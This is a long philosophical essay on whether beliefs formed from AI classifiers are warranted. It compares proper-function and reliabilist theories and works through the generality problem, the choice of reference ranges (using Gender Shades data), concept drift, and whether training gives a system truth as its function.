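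Plantinga later distinguished two environments. The *maxi-environment* consists of the general conditions of life on Earth, such as light, air, visible objects, other people and the regularities of nature. The *mini-environment* is the detailed situation in which someone forms a particular belief, except for whether the belief is true. Knowledge requires both to be favourable. In the parking case the maxi-environment is favourable, but the mini-environment is not, because it includes the destruction of the van.

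It is hard to say what makes a mini-environment favourable. Plantinga's proposal starts from the fact that a person can detect some features of the situation and not others. Let $M$ be the whole mini-environment and $D$ the part of it that the person can detect. Then $M$ is favourable to a belief $B$ if

$$P(B \mid D \text{ and } S) \geq r \quad \text{for every fact } S \text{ in } M \text{ but not in } D,$$

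where $P$ is objective probability and $r$ is some reasonably high number. In other words, no undetected fact may make the belief improbable when we add it to what the person can detect. Suppose you see Paul in his driveway across the street, unaware that his identical twin Peter is visiting. The fact that Peter is there makes it much less probable that the man you see is Paul, so the mini-environment is unfavourable and you don't know that it is Paul. The mixed-up photographs at the dermatologist's clinic get the same verdict.

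Thad Botham showed that this proposal excludes too much. In his version Paul is an only child, but a moment before you see him, his uncle in London lies to a friend, saying that Paul has an identical twin who is visiting Paul right now. You can't detect this remark, but adding it to what you can detect makes it much less probable that the man is Paul. The proposal therefore implies that you don't know it is Paul. But a lie you never hear, told thousands of miles away, surely doesn't affect whether you know who is across the street.

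As a repair, Boyce and Plantinga suggest that a mini-environment is favourable if no undetected fact in it rules out anything we take for granted when forming a belief. For example, when we look at a clock we take for granted that it is running, and when we recognise Paul we take for granted that nobody nearby looks exactly like him. The mini-environment in the case of the uncle's lie passes this test because there is no twin. Boyce and Plantinga admit that it is difficult to say what it is to take something for granted, and they expect someone to find another counterexample.

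Graham suggests that a mini-environment is favourable exactly when the way the belief is formed is *safe*. If he is right, proper functionalists and reliabilists treat accidentally true beliefs in the same way, and proper function adds nothing there. Boyce and Plantinga would disagree, because they think we can't explain what makes a true belief accidental without mentioning the design plan.

### Functions without a designer

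Plantinga officially leaves open whether God or evolution gave people their design plans, but he then argues that only a conscious designer could have done so. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, finds those arguments "entirely ineffective" and thinks natural selection could supply design plans just as well.

He starts from the *etiological* theory of functions, on which a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing persists. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is a function of the heart, while the thumping noise it makes is only a side effect, however regular. A heart functions normally if it works the way hearts did when selection favoured them. A thing can function normally without performing its function. Graham mentions a car on a garage lift, which may be in perfect order but can't take anyone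 anywhere. A badly diseased heart no longer works normally, though its function is still to pump blood.

Graham then defines warrant in these terms. Unless something defeats it, a belief is warranted if and only if it comes from a process that

- has forming true beliefs as a function,
- is functioning normally, and
- is reliable in normal conditions when it functions normally.

*Normal conditions* are conditions like those in which the process acquired its function. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske have both argued that functions can come from learning by trial and error as well as from biological selection. Trained systems learn by a kind of trial and error, so this argument is relevant to them.

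Tyler Burge, whom Graham counts among those with similar views, divides warrant into justification, which involves reasons available to the believer, and *entitlement*, which a person can have without being able to say or even understand what it rests on. A small child who sees a ball is entitled to believe that a ball is there. The entitlement depends on how reliable perception is in the kind of environment that gave perceptual states their content (for example, that made a certain visual state a perception of a ball and not of something else). This environment plays much the same role as Graham's normal conditions. Burge derives the standard from the nature of perception and belief. He doesn't think biological functions can set it, because natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, which is not the same as representing the world accurately. To judge a classifier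 on Graham's account, someone would have to find out which of its effects explain why it persists, whereas on Burge's they would first have to find out whether it represents anything.

### When the surroundings change

Graham's definition requires a process to be reliable in normal conditions but doesn't require the believer to be in those conditions now. Vicki, the thinker in the vat, therefore keeps her warrant. Her visual system has the function of producing true beliefs, still works normally, and is reliable in the environment where it acquired that function. According to Graham, her faculties' success in that environment matters in the vat because it explains why she has those faculties and sets the standard for how they should work, which they still meet.

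Michael Bergmann holds a similar view about justification. He drops Plantinga's condition on the environment, keeps the other three, and adds that the person must not take the belief to be defeated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes this view's appeal. People who respond to their experience as they should remain justified even if a demon deceives them, but justification is still connected to truth, because their ways of forming beliefs would be reliable in the right environment.

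Plantinga and Boyce say that victims of a deceiving demon have justified beliefs, but that most of those beliefs lack warrant because of the victims' bad luck. Reliabilists who judge a process by its record in the believer's own world agree that most of those beliefs lack warrant.

Some of this disagreement is verbal, because what Graham calls warrant comes in at least five grades, some of which fall short of knowledge. Vicki keeps only one ingredient of warrant in Plantinga's sense.

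For a trained system, that ingredient may have little practical use. Suppose the mole classifier has learned what melanomas look like, and a hospital installs it in a clinic whose camera distorts colours. Its outputs there might keep Graham's lower grade of warrant, if such a system can have the right function at all. Knowing that the fault lay with the camera would help the hospital decide what to repair, but the dermatologist still wouldn't know how often the classifier is right at that clinic.

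### Swampman

A being without a history poses a problem if proper function depends on history. Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning destroys him and, by chance, turns the tree into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, returns to Davidson's house and continues writing his article. Davidson told the story to make a point about the content of thoughts, but in 1993 Ernest Sosa used it against Plantinga. Sosa argued that it seems possible for Swampman to have warranted beliefs soon after the lightning strike, if not immediately, even though he apparently has no design plan, since nobody designed him and he did not evolve.

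Plantinga doubted that Swampman is possible. He said that failing to see that something is impossible is different from seeing that it is possible, and gave the example of gold with an atomic weight of 14, which he also couldn't see to be impossible. He also replied that if a being with beliefs could come into existence by chance, it could presumably have a design plan too. Swampman could, after all, get drunk or have a heart attack from swimming too hard. Sosa had said that if a design plan could arise without any kind of design, he no longer understood what the words meant.

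The exchange illustrates a dilemma that James Taylor raised in 1991 and that Tolly defends. If proper functionalists deny that Swampman's beliefs have warrant, they contradict what seems obvious about him. If they say the beliefs do have warrant, because a design plan can arise by chance, the plan no longer seems to explain anything that reliability doesn't.

Boyce and Plantinga are willing to deny that Swampman's beliefs have warrant. They argue that there is no way Swampman is supposed to form beliefs, so when he gets something right, it is an accident, much as in a Gettier case. Bergmann thinks that people's judgments about Swampman's justification vary with their judgments about whether he is functioning properly. But Boyce and Moon, in *In Defense of Proper Functionalism*, concede that even when they remind themselves that Swampman has no design plan, they find it hard to picture him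 chatting and writing philosophy papers without thinking that he knows things.

They try to explain the intuition away. They think it rests on the principle that if one person's belief has warrant, so does the same belief in anyone who forms it in the same way in relevantly similar surroundings. Swampman forms beliefs just as we do, so by this principle he has knowledge if we do. Their counterexample draws on research into infants, who by four months can predict where a moving object will reappear from behind a screen. People seem to be born with a tendency to believe that hidden objects continue to exist.

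Billy is a human infant with a genetic defect. When a red ball rolls behind a screen, he believes that it has ceased to exist. In one laboratory experiment, a hidden laser destroys each red ball as soon as it is out of sight, so he is right, but Boyce and Moon deny that he knows. Zork is an alien child on a planet where certain red spheres vanish when someone stops looking at them. His species naturally believes that they do, and Zork knows when one has vanished. Now suppose that Zork's people abduct Billy, and that he and Zork watch the same sphere go behind the same screen. Boyce and Moon conclude that Zork knows the sphere has ceased to exist and Billy doesn't, even though their brains did exactly the same thing and they formed the same belief in the same way in the same place. If they are right, the principle is false and we have lost our reason for crediting Swampman with knowledge.

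Tolly objects that the laboratory case doesn't specify how long Billy will stay there. If the scientists are going to release him in a week, he will soon be wrong about every red ball he loses sight of, so a reliabilist can also deny that his belief has warrant. If they are going to keep him there for life and destroy every ball, it is much less obvious that his belief lacks warrant. In their later paper, Boyce and Moon answer with Sally, an ordinary infant at home who correctly believes that a ball behind the couch still exists. In a week, the same scientists will abduct her and, for the rest of her life, destroy every red object she loses sight of. Her way of forming beliefs is about to become as unreliable as Billy's, but she does know that the ball still exists. This is a good reply to the version in which Billy is released. Boyce and Moon admit that it is more tempting to grant him warrant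 in the version in which he stays, and there they rely on their view that he is still right only by coincidence.

The same paper discusses accidental improvements, which are less outlandish than Swampman. In Tolly's example, hard blows to the eye sockets leave a girl called Liz able to distinguish twice as many shades of colour as anyone else. Boyce and Moon accept that she has knowledge if her brain has adapted to the richer signals in the way that brains are supposed to. They deny it if the blows also rewired her brain at random and the new wiring happened to be accurate. They compare this second case to that of Gloria, whose sister secretly spins the hands of a clock, which by chance land on the right time. The clock keeps running, and three hours later Gloria looks at it and correctly believes that it is almost three. By then her belief could not easily go wrong, but Boyce and Moon think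 that she still doesn't know the time.

That judgment is less convincing the longer the clock has been running. If the clock had kept perfect time for ten years, most people would probably say the family knew the time from it. Plantinga himself hesitated over a similar case from William Hasker, in which a random mutation leaves a man called Geoffrey blind but able to find his way by sensing magnetic fields. In *Warrant*, Plantinga compares Geoffrey to a radio that works better than ever after a small rock falls on it, and concludes that in a way Geoffrey knows where he is and in a way he doesn't.

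Graham accepts that Swampman can have warranted beliefs, and even knowledge, and looks for a theory of functions that allows this. One candidate is the *organisational theory*, which ties a thing's function to its part in keeping a living system going. The heart's pumping keeps the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. Swampman's heart does this from its first few beats, so it can have a function even though he has no ancestors. His eyesight could acquire a function almost as quickly, by guiding him to food and away from traffic. Graham has suggested to Boyce and Moon a similar reading of Liz's case, in which feedback explains why the changes in her brain persist and so gives her visual system new functions.

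This brings back the other half of Taylor's dilemma. Tolly points out that if having mostly true beliefs is itself good for a creature, requiring that its faculties benefit it amounts to requiring that they be reliable. The two requirements do seem to differ on the organisational theory, though. Sam's belief that he has a lesion is perfectly reliable but does nothing to keep the lesion there, so the process behind it would have no function. And if someone put Swampman in a vat after a year of ordinary life, his eyesight could keep its function for a while after it had stopped being reliable.

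The Swampman case has a counterpart for classifiers. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as a trained classifier, the resulting network would give the same answer for every photograph. By a simple reliabilist standard, its outputs would be just as warranted as the trained classifier's, but by an etiological standard they would have no warrant until the network had acquired a suitable history.

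### Verdicts on the three kinds of luck

The reliabilist and proper-function standards mostly agree about lucky guesses, and they need similar extra conditions to handle beliefs that are true by accident. They differ most over accidental reliability.

| Case | Reliable processes | Proper function |
|---|---|---|
| **Lucky guess:** the climber's optimism | No warrant, because optimism yields too few truths | No warrant, because the optimism isn't aimed at truth |
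| **Lucky guess:** "melanoma" for every patient on a melanoma ward | Passes, because every answer there is true | No warrant if its makers meant it for ordinary clinics, where it is unreliable |
| **Accidental hit:** the stopped clock, the mixed-up photographs | The process passes, and only a condition such as safety rules out knowledge | The four conditions pass, and only the mini-environment rules out knowledge; Graham's lower grade of warrant remains |
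| **Accidental reliability:** the real barn, with mist hiding the fakes | Passes while the mist lasts, unless it could easily have lifted | No knowledge for Plantinga, because the hidden fakes make the mini-environment unfavourable |
| **Accidental reliability:** Sam's lesion | Passes on a narrow description of the process and fails on a broad one | No warrant, because the belief has no place in the design plan |
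| **Accidental reliability:** Truetemp | Passes, unless he is ignoring a defeater | Depends on whether the surgeon's device gave him a new design plan |
| **Accidental reliability:** the classifier that responds to rulers | Passes while staff keep using rulers | Depends on what function, if any, its training gave it |

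## Fixing the process and the environment to be judged

Several of these verdicts depend on how we describe the process, as with Sam's lesion, or on which environment we measure it in, as with the classifier that responds to rulers. An assessor therefore has to specify both the process and the environment before measuring anything.

*Algorithm and Parameters* separates the problem of which acts of belief-forming count as uses of the same process from the problem of where we should count that process's successes. Lyons imagines a process that yields mostly true beliefs beside some rocks but not a few feet away, and asks whether it is reliable beside the rocks. He thinks there is no obvious general answer.

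### One diagnosis, many processes

When the dermatologist reads "melanoma" on the screen and believes it, a particular chain of events leads from the camera to the belief. Reliability is a feature of general types of process, and this chain belongs to many types. The dermatologist has

- believed something on a computer screen,
- believed the output of a diagnostic program,
- believed the output of this version of this classifier,
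- believed its output about a photograph with a ruler in it, and
- believed its output about a photograph taken on a Wednesday.

Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of photographs with rulers and 60% of those without. A diagnosis from a photograph with a ruler may then be justified if the process is "believing this classifier about photographs with rulers", but not if it is "believing this classifier". This is the generality problem, best known from *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998). In the paper's example, Smith looks out of a window and recognises a maple tree. Her process can be described as using her eyesight, which is fairly reliable, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window glass), which people generally do badly.

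Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism has no implications about any belief until someone says which type of process matters. Saying that "the relevant type" must be reliable is like saying that "the suitable type of horse" wins races, which explains nothing if we identify suitable horses by their results. They therefore want a rule for choosing the type that is general, gives plausible verdicts and stays true to reliabilism. A theory that recognised only two processes, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would be reliabilist in name only.

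Everyday categories don't supply such a rule. A hasty glance is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. After reviewing the options in common sense, science and conversational context, Conee and Feldman called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

### Evidence, algorithms and statistics

Juan Comesaña proposes that the relevant type of process is forming a particular belief on the basis of particular evidence. The dermatologist's process would be believing that a patient has melanoma because the screen shows "melanoma". A colleague who also checks that the photograph is sharp has more evidence and so uses a different process, which seems right.

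Wallbridge (2016), in *Solving the Current Generality Problem*, objects that these types are too narrow. Henry knows he is driving among fake barns, but not that the fakes are all green and the real barns all red. He sees a red barn and believes that there is a red barn in the field. Every red barn there is real, so on Comesaña's proposal his process is reliable. Wallbridge thinks Henry is clearly not justified, because he would just as readily have taken a green fake for a real barn. Comesaña could use a broader type of evidence, such as barn-like experiences of any colour, but he would then have to say how broad the type should be, which is the generality problem again.

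With classifiers, the types can also be too broad. A user who sees only the word on the screen has the same evidence whether the photograph resembles the training examples or looks nothing like them.

Lyons identifies a process by its *algorithm*, the exact step-by-step procedure that produced the belief, and its *parameters*, the general psychological variables that affect how the procedure runs, such as attention and the contrast of the image on the retina. Beliefs about different things can come from the same process. If no injury could destroy someone's ability to recognise dogs without also destroying their ability to recognise cats, the two abilities use the same algorithm. Lyons accepts the awkward consequence that if a birdwatcher uses the same algorithm and parameters for all birds, all of the resulting beliefs are equally justified, even if the birdwatcher is unknowingly much better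 with some species than with others.

By this standard, if a user simply believes whatever the mole classifier displays, all of that person's uses of it probably belong to one process. The same network with the same weights handles every photograph, and the user responds to every output in the same way. But if engineers could disable the network's response to rulers and leave its response to moles intact, the network might count as running two algorithms under Lyons's test.

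James Beebe's proposal pays more attention to differences in accuracy. He begins with uses of a process that solve the same kind of problem, by the same algorithm, in systems with the same basic cognitive capacities. He then divides this type $T$ by every factor $F$ that is *statistically relevant*, meaning that

$$P(\text{true belief} \mid T \text{ and } F) \neq P(\text{true belief} \mid T).$$

The relevant type is the broadest one that contains the belief and that no such factor divides further. For eyesight, lighting and distance would matter, but the day of the week presumably wouldn't. For the mole classifier, the presence of a ruler would matter. The proposal is attractive because it separates good conditions from bad ones without relying on anyone's intuitions about justification.

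Beebe's rule divides types further than he wants. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that if the rule selects a type at all, that type is perfectly reliable for a true belief and perfectly unreliable for a false one. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time, and we separate its correct outputs from its mistakes. Both groups come from the same algorithm, but belonging to the first raises the probability of truth from 0.95 to 1. Membership is therefore statistically relevant, so under the rule we must divide the type. The same argument works for any type whose reliability is not already 1 or 0.

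Lyons illustrates the problem with someone who "multiplies" numbers by adding them. Among positive whole numbers, this gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. The method is right for one pair in 100 if both numbers can be anything from 1 to 10, for one pair in nine if they can be anything from 1 to 3, and always if both must be 2. Because each restriction changes the probability of truth, Beebe's rule narrows the process to "adding to multiply 2 by 2". But this person is no more justified in believing that 2 × 2 = 4 than in believing that 3 × 3 = 6.

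It doesn't help enough to require that we pick out each group without mentioning whether its beliefs are true. Dutant and Olsson imagine a Smith who takes any tree with biggish leaves for a maple. This method is poor in general but does much better near maple trees, and we can describe a place as "near maple trees" without mentioning whether Smith's belief is true. Similarly, the program that calls every mole a melanoma would be perfectly reliable if we judged it only on a melanoma ward. Dutant and Olsson also show that counting only large differences in accuracy, or only those that cross a threshold for reliability, leads to much the same collapse. *A new statistical solution to the generality problem* (2018) accepts their refutation of Beebe's proposal and offers a repaired version. Tolly (2019) rejects that version in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*.

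### Why count fewer cases?

If we can't safely narrow the process, we can narrow the set of cases over which we measure its reliability. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that AI gives us good reason to do this. He imagines a user who cannot see a picture and simply believes a vision system's output about its contents. The designers report that the system was right about more than 90% of the held-out pictures.

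That figure covers a small sample of the pictures the system could be given. Many possible inputs are static, and most classifiers have no way to answer "none of these". Small changes to a picture of a yellow bus can make a classifier label it an ostrich. Restricting the test to realistic pictures doesn't solve the problem. When Alcorn and colleagues showed a vision model ordinary vehicles in many different poses, it misclassified 97% of the poses. It labelled an overturned school bus as a snowplow. It also labelled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute, with high confidence. Other researchers found unedited photographs that models misclassify, including one of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel that a model labelled as a banana.

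Buijsman concludes that practically no learned system is reliable over all possible inputs. Yet he thinks people can clearly get justified beliefs from these systems, which often do better than humans at the tasks and on the kinds of cases they were trained for. For example, a simple model can predict house prices better than people do, as long as the houses resemble those in its training data. If such beliefs are justified, and justification requires reliability, then the system must only need to be reliable over a smaller range of inputs. Buijsman considers the reply that we should describe the process more narrowly, but Comesaña's and Lyons's proposals both put all the user's beliefs of this sort into broad types, and Beebe's proposal fails.

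A sceptic could deny that these beliefs are justified. A user who knows nothing about a system except its output might have no justified beliefs from it, however well it works. Buijsman's user has probably heard that the system tested well, which makes their justification easier to accept but also gives the user some ordinary evidence.

A reliabilist could also object that reliability was never meant to be measured on inputs like static. Conee and Feldman borrow a definition from William Alston on which a reliable process yields mostly truths over "a wide range of situations of the sort we typically encounter". *Beyond transparency* (2025), which defends a reliabilist account of trust in algorithms, also follows Alston in judging reliability over "an appropriate range of cases". These definitions exclude the strangest inputs, but they don't specify which situations are typical for a piece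 of software or which range is appropriate.

### Candidate ranges

Judging a system on all possible inputs prevents anyone from choosing cases that make it look good. But the result depends heavily on inputs that no user will ever submit. The test is also too strict, since many natural abilities would fail it. Graham's example is a bird that recognises others by the colour of their beaks, which works in the wild but would fail with painted cardboard.

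Another option is to judge the process in conditions like those in the training data. This is the most direct way to apply Graham's idea that a process must be reliable in the normal conditions in which it acquired its function. It also helps explain why success in those conditions is no accident. But a training set can leave out normal cases. Researchers have found that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a vision system classify it as a speed-limit sign. Buijsman thinks we should blame the data for omitting such signs, not the drivers for using the system on roads where they exist.

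Choosing the environment by the designers' intentions gives the right result in this case, because the makers of a self-driving car intend it to recognise stop signs with tape on them. But designers can be too ambitious or too modest. The makers of GPT-3, an early large language model, probably meant to build a bigger version of its predecessor, and its range of abilities surprised them. It would be odd if users could not get justified beliefs from it on some task just because nobody had planned for that task.

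Someone deciding whether to buy or install a system would naturally judge its reliability under the conditions of actual use. This choice also fits the traditional engineering definition of reliability, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives as the probability of performing an intended function without failure for a specified period under specified operating conditions. But a system can work very well for most users and very badly for a few, and those few can learn little about the outputs that concern them from an average over all users.

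Buijsman prefers to start from the particular output and count cases close to it. One way to define closeness comes from Wachter and colleagues. If $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs, each with several features $k$, the distance between them is

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of feature $k$ from its own median in the data. Dividing by it stops a feature measured in large numbers from swamping the others. Suppose the median deviation among loan applicants is 10 years for age and $15,000 for income. Two applicants who differ by 5 years and $3,000 are 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 apart. If they differ by 5 years and $30,000, they are 2.5 apart. The range then contains every plausible input within some chosen distance of the actual one.

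Buijsman also limits the range of cases to those with similar content. A vision system can be good at recognizing teapots and hammers but bad at recognizing screens and printers, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right when it identifies an object as a printer. To assess the output "hammer", we should count the nearby cases in which the system outputs "hammer", including its false alarms, and those in which the object is a hammer, including the ones it misses.

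The formula leaves a lot to judgment. It works well for a loan application but less well for images, because moving the camera slightly can change almost every pixel in a photograph of a mole, while adding a ruler may change only a small part of the picture. Buijsman also does not say how far the range should extend, but he insists that we choose it without looking at where the system succeeds. Otherwise we could shrink the range around any correct answer until it contained nothing else, and the person who adds instead of multiplying would count as reliable at 2 × 2. The range must also be reasonably large, and success within it must not be accidental, though he leaves the full account of accidental success to later work.

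Under this proposal, Fortuna, who takes yellow buildings for barns, probably fails, because a barn of another colour is a small change from the one she sees. Athena, who recognises barns in the ordinary way, passes unless the district of fakes is large and varied enough to fill the whole range. The classifier that responds to rulers could fail for the same reason as Fortuna, even at a clinic where staff always use rulers, because a photograph of the same mole without a ruler is a close and plausible alternative.

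Much here depends on plausibility. Young birds recognise their parents by a red spot on the beak, and Buijsman says that we should not test them with spots of another colour, partly because their method relies on red. Someone could object in the same way to testing the classifier on moles without rulers, since it relies on rulers. The difference must be that moles without rulers are common, whereas parents with green spots are not. But then the range depends on what normally happens, and Buijsman had hoped to avoid relying on a notion of normality.

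### One classifier, several verdicts

Whether a real system counts as reliable can depend on the range of cases over which it is judged. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that labelled faces "male" or "female". They used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and grouped them by skin type and perceived gender. In the spring of 2017, IBM's program labelled 87.9% of the faces correctly overall, but the figure was 99.7% for lighter-skinned men, 92.9% for lighter-skinned women, 88.0% for darker-skinned men and 65.3% for darker-skinned women.

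Buijsman uses these results to argue against measuring reliability over normal faces or over everyone on whom people use the program. He describes the group with the highest accuracy, around 99%, as white men, and thinks users could plausibly have justified beliefs about them even though the program did badly with others. He assumes that the training data consisted mainly of such faces, and so takes this success to be no accident. The companies did not disclose their training data, so for IBM's program this assumption is a guess.

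The figure of 99% covers only white men, for whom the right answer is always "male", so a program that gave that answer for every face would score 100%. Using only those faces selects the range partly by the correct answer. Buijsman's requirement of similar content corrects this, provided that the range also includes women. Buolamwini and Gebru's percentages imply that, among lighter-skinned people, IBM's program labelled 384 men correctly and one incorrectly, and labelled 21 women "male". For the output "male", that is 384 right out of 406 relevant cases, or 94.6%. Among darker-skinned people, it labelled 177 women correctly and 94 incorrectly, and labelled 38 men "female". For the output "female", that is 177 out of 309, or 57.3%.

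Suppose that justification requires 90% reliability, and that the program correctly labels a lighter-skinned man "male" and a darker-skinned woman "female". The table gives estimates of the program's reliability over each range. The estimates use skin type as a crude measure of similarity between faces and, except in the all-inputs row, assume that accuracy for each group stays the same from place to place. The training data are unknown, so a government collection of faces called IJB-A stands in for them. In IJB-A, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

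| Range | Estimated reliability | "Male", for the lighter-skinned man | "Female", for the darker-skinned woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible images | Very low | Fails | Fails |
| Conditions like the training data (the IJB-A mix) | 94.9% | Passes | Passes |
| Conditions the designers intended (everyone, in the mix of the six parliaments) | 87.9% | Fails | Fails |
| Actual use in Iceland's parliament | 96.5% | Passes | Passes |
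| Actual use in Senegal's parliament | 78.2% | Fails | Fails |
| Similar faces and similar content | 94.6% and 57.3% | Passes | Fails |

Only the last range separates the two outputs. With the other ranges, the verdict on the woman's photograph depends on how many people unlike her are in the pool. If she visited Iceland's parliament, for instance, the program's output about her would pass because it works well for nearly everyone else there. This seems to be the best argument for Buijsman's range. However, the verdicts also depend on the threshold. If we raised it to 95%, even the output about the lighter-skinned man would fail everywhere except in Iceland.

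### Reliability at a time

An environment is defined by a period as well as a place. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, retailers' programs predicted demand accurately, but their predictions became badly wrong when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud detectors also became less accurate, because they flagged sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious and many honest customers were now making them. The programs had not changed, but the patterns they relied on no longer held. Engineers call this *concept drift*. It is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use.

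Pooling all the results can hide such a change. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time for two years and 60% of the time for the next six months, with the same number of predictions every month. Its reliability over the whole period is 88%. With a threshold of 90%, even the beliefs people formed while the program was working well would be unjustified, and with a threshold of 85%, even those they formed after it became less reliable would be justified. It is better to measure the two periods separately, although an assessor may not know at the time that the first has ended.

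The system can change too. A company may replace the model behind its online classifier, and a clinic may buy a new camera. For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends tying reported failure rates to a versioned description of how they were measured, instead of treating them as facts about the model alone.

### What to write down before measuring

An assessor who settles these questions after seeing the results can easily end up with a range in which the system happens to do well. The assessor of the mole classifier should therefore record the following beforehand:

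- The process, including the version of the software, the camera, and any checks the dermatologist makes, such as rejecting blurred photographs or asking for a second opinion.
- The claim under assessment. For "this mole is a melanoma", the count should include both harmless moles that the classifier labels "melanoma" and melanomas that it misses.
- The environment, meaning which clinics and patients count, and how much weight each group gets in the average.
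- The rule for similar cases, if the aim is to judge a single output. It should say which differences matter, such as skin type or the presence of a ruler, and how large they can be.
- The period that the figure covers, and the events that would end it early, such as a software update or a new camera.
- The level of reliability required, and whether a missed melanoma counts for more than a false alarm.

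## Deciding whether training made truth the system's function

To measure reliability alone, an assessor could now count the system's true and false beliefs. Proper functionalists also need to know whether the process that produces those beliefs has truth as its purpose. For human eyesight, they can appeal to God or natural selection. For a trained system, they have to look at what its makers wanted and what its training rewarded, which may differ.

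### Design functions and etiological functions

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, distinguish two ways in which an artefact can have a function. A *design function* comes from the designer's intentions and doesn't require success. Their example is the Museum of Failed Inventions, whose exhibits never did what they were designed to do. An *etiological function* comes from a history of success. A kitchen knife has both. Its designer meant it to cut, and earlier knives cut well enough to benefit their owners, which is partly why knives still exist.

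Each kind of function has its own norms. A thing works properly by design norms if it works as its designer intended, and by etiological norms if it works in a way that reliably fulfils its function in normal conditions. The two usually agree, but Simion and Kelp describe a cancer-diagnosis system whose faulty design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It does everything its design specifies. But cancer-diagnosis systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so this one is malfunctioning by etiological norms. Simion and Kelp hold that etiological norms override design norms when the two conflict, because reliably doing the job comes first for anything that has a function.

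Their verdict on the faulty system seems right, but the makers' intentions might explain it just as well. The makers presumably wanted a system that finds tumours but drew up a bad plan, much like Plantinga's incompetent angel. The appeal to history also has trouble with new inventions. The first cancer-diagnosis program had no successful predecessors, so at first it could have had only a design function, unless its training counts as a history of success.

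### Trustworthiness and warrant

Simion and Kelp write about trustworthiness, which they define as a disposition to meet one's obligations. A machine's obligations come from its functions, so it can be trustworthy without goodwill or good character.

Nyrup (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, objects that a system can reliably fulfil its function and still be untrustworthy if that function works against the interests of the person who trusts it. J. Adam Carter raises a similar dilemma. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching. If every function creates obligations, the recommender could be maximally trustworthy while spreading conspiracy theories. If only representational functions (roughly, functions of getting things right) create obligations, AlphaCode can't count as trustworthy under the theory, because its function is to write useful code.

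Kelp and Simion (2024), in a reply also titled *Trustworthy AI*, accept that non-representational functions count. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not preventing conspiracy theories, because that isn't its function. Similarly, someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out a killing the boss has ordered. Moral norms govern whether and how people should use the recommender, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is. Nyrup would prefer to derive a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. Kelp and Simion think this would subject too many machines to moral norms, including machines that have replaced factory workers.

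The dilemma is a much smaller problem for a theory of warrant than for a theory of trustworthiness. Someone who believes a video because YouTube recommended it gets no warrant from the recommender's skill at holding attention. Plantinga and Graham already require a process to have truth as its aim or function, so they can accept the restriction that causes problems for a theory of trustworthiness. AlphaCode's programs aren't true or false, though a programmer's belief that one of them works is.

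Trustworthiness also depends less on the present surroundings than warrant does. Replying to Dong-yong Choi, Kelp and Simion say a satnav that nobody ever installs in a car breaches no obligation, because it only has to guide people when functioning normally in normal conditions. So a good mole classifier could still be trustworthy in a clinic with a distorting camera, though its outputs there might have little warrant.

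The claim that etiological norms override design norms needs a restriction when we apply it to warrant. A malfunction should count only against the outputs it affects. Suppose the faulty diagnostic system misses simple tumours but recognises one rare kind almost perfectly. A doctor could surely learn from it that a patient has the rare kind.

### Where selection happens

It isn't obvious that training provides the kind of history an etiological function requires, since a single network's weights change and nothing reproduces. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, describes *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI system that influence what the system does and can gain or lose influence through selection. The mole classifier's response to rulers would be one such pattern, and training strengthened it because the response lowered the loss.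 This is at least close to the trial-and-error learning that Millikan and Dretske accept as a source of functions.

Developers and customers also select whole systems. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a training loop that runs many instances of a model, carries the rewarded ones into the next round and drops the rest. After release, a customer may give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. Developers can also keep or abandon training recipes. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models this as evolution in a population of recipes, and warns that it can fail when later training improves a proxy but makes the system worse at what people use it for.

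Selection in training and selection by customers may favour different things. Suppose training strengthened whatever matched the biopsy results, but hospitals kept buying the classifier because it shortened their waiting lists. A much less accurate program might have sold just as well. Training history seems the better guide for judging a particular output, because training shaped the process that produced it, while hospitals' purchases don't change any weights.

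The classifier's response to rulers seems to meet Graham's definition as well as a response to the edges and colours of moles would. The response survived training because it led to correct labels on the training photographs. Producing correct labels is therefore its function, it functions normally whenever the classifier detects a ruler, and it is reliable in conditions like those of the training. A proper functionalist could object that nobody meant the program to look for rulers, but that objection appeals to design norms, which Simion and Kelp say etiological norms override.

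Training rewarded agreement with the labels, so if a pathologist had mislabelled a mole, repeating the mistake would have lowered the loss. Truth explains which responses survived training, but only because biopsies are usually right. The link between reward and truth is often much looser in language model training.

### What each stage of training rewards

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes three stages in training a current language model. Pre-training uses large amounts of text from the web. The next stage uses higher-quality text and worked examples of reasoning. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. This stage now tends to use more computing power than pre-training. Developers also train models on human preferences between answers. To find out whether training strengthened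 a behavior because it produced true outputs, we can ask whether false outputs would have scored just as well.

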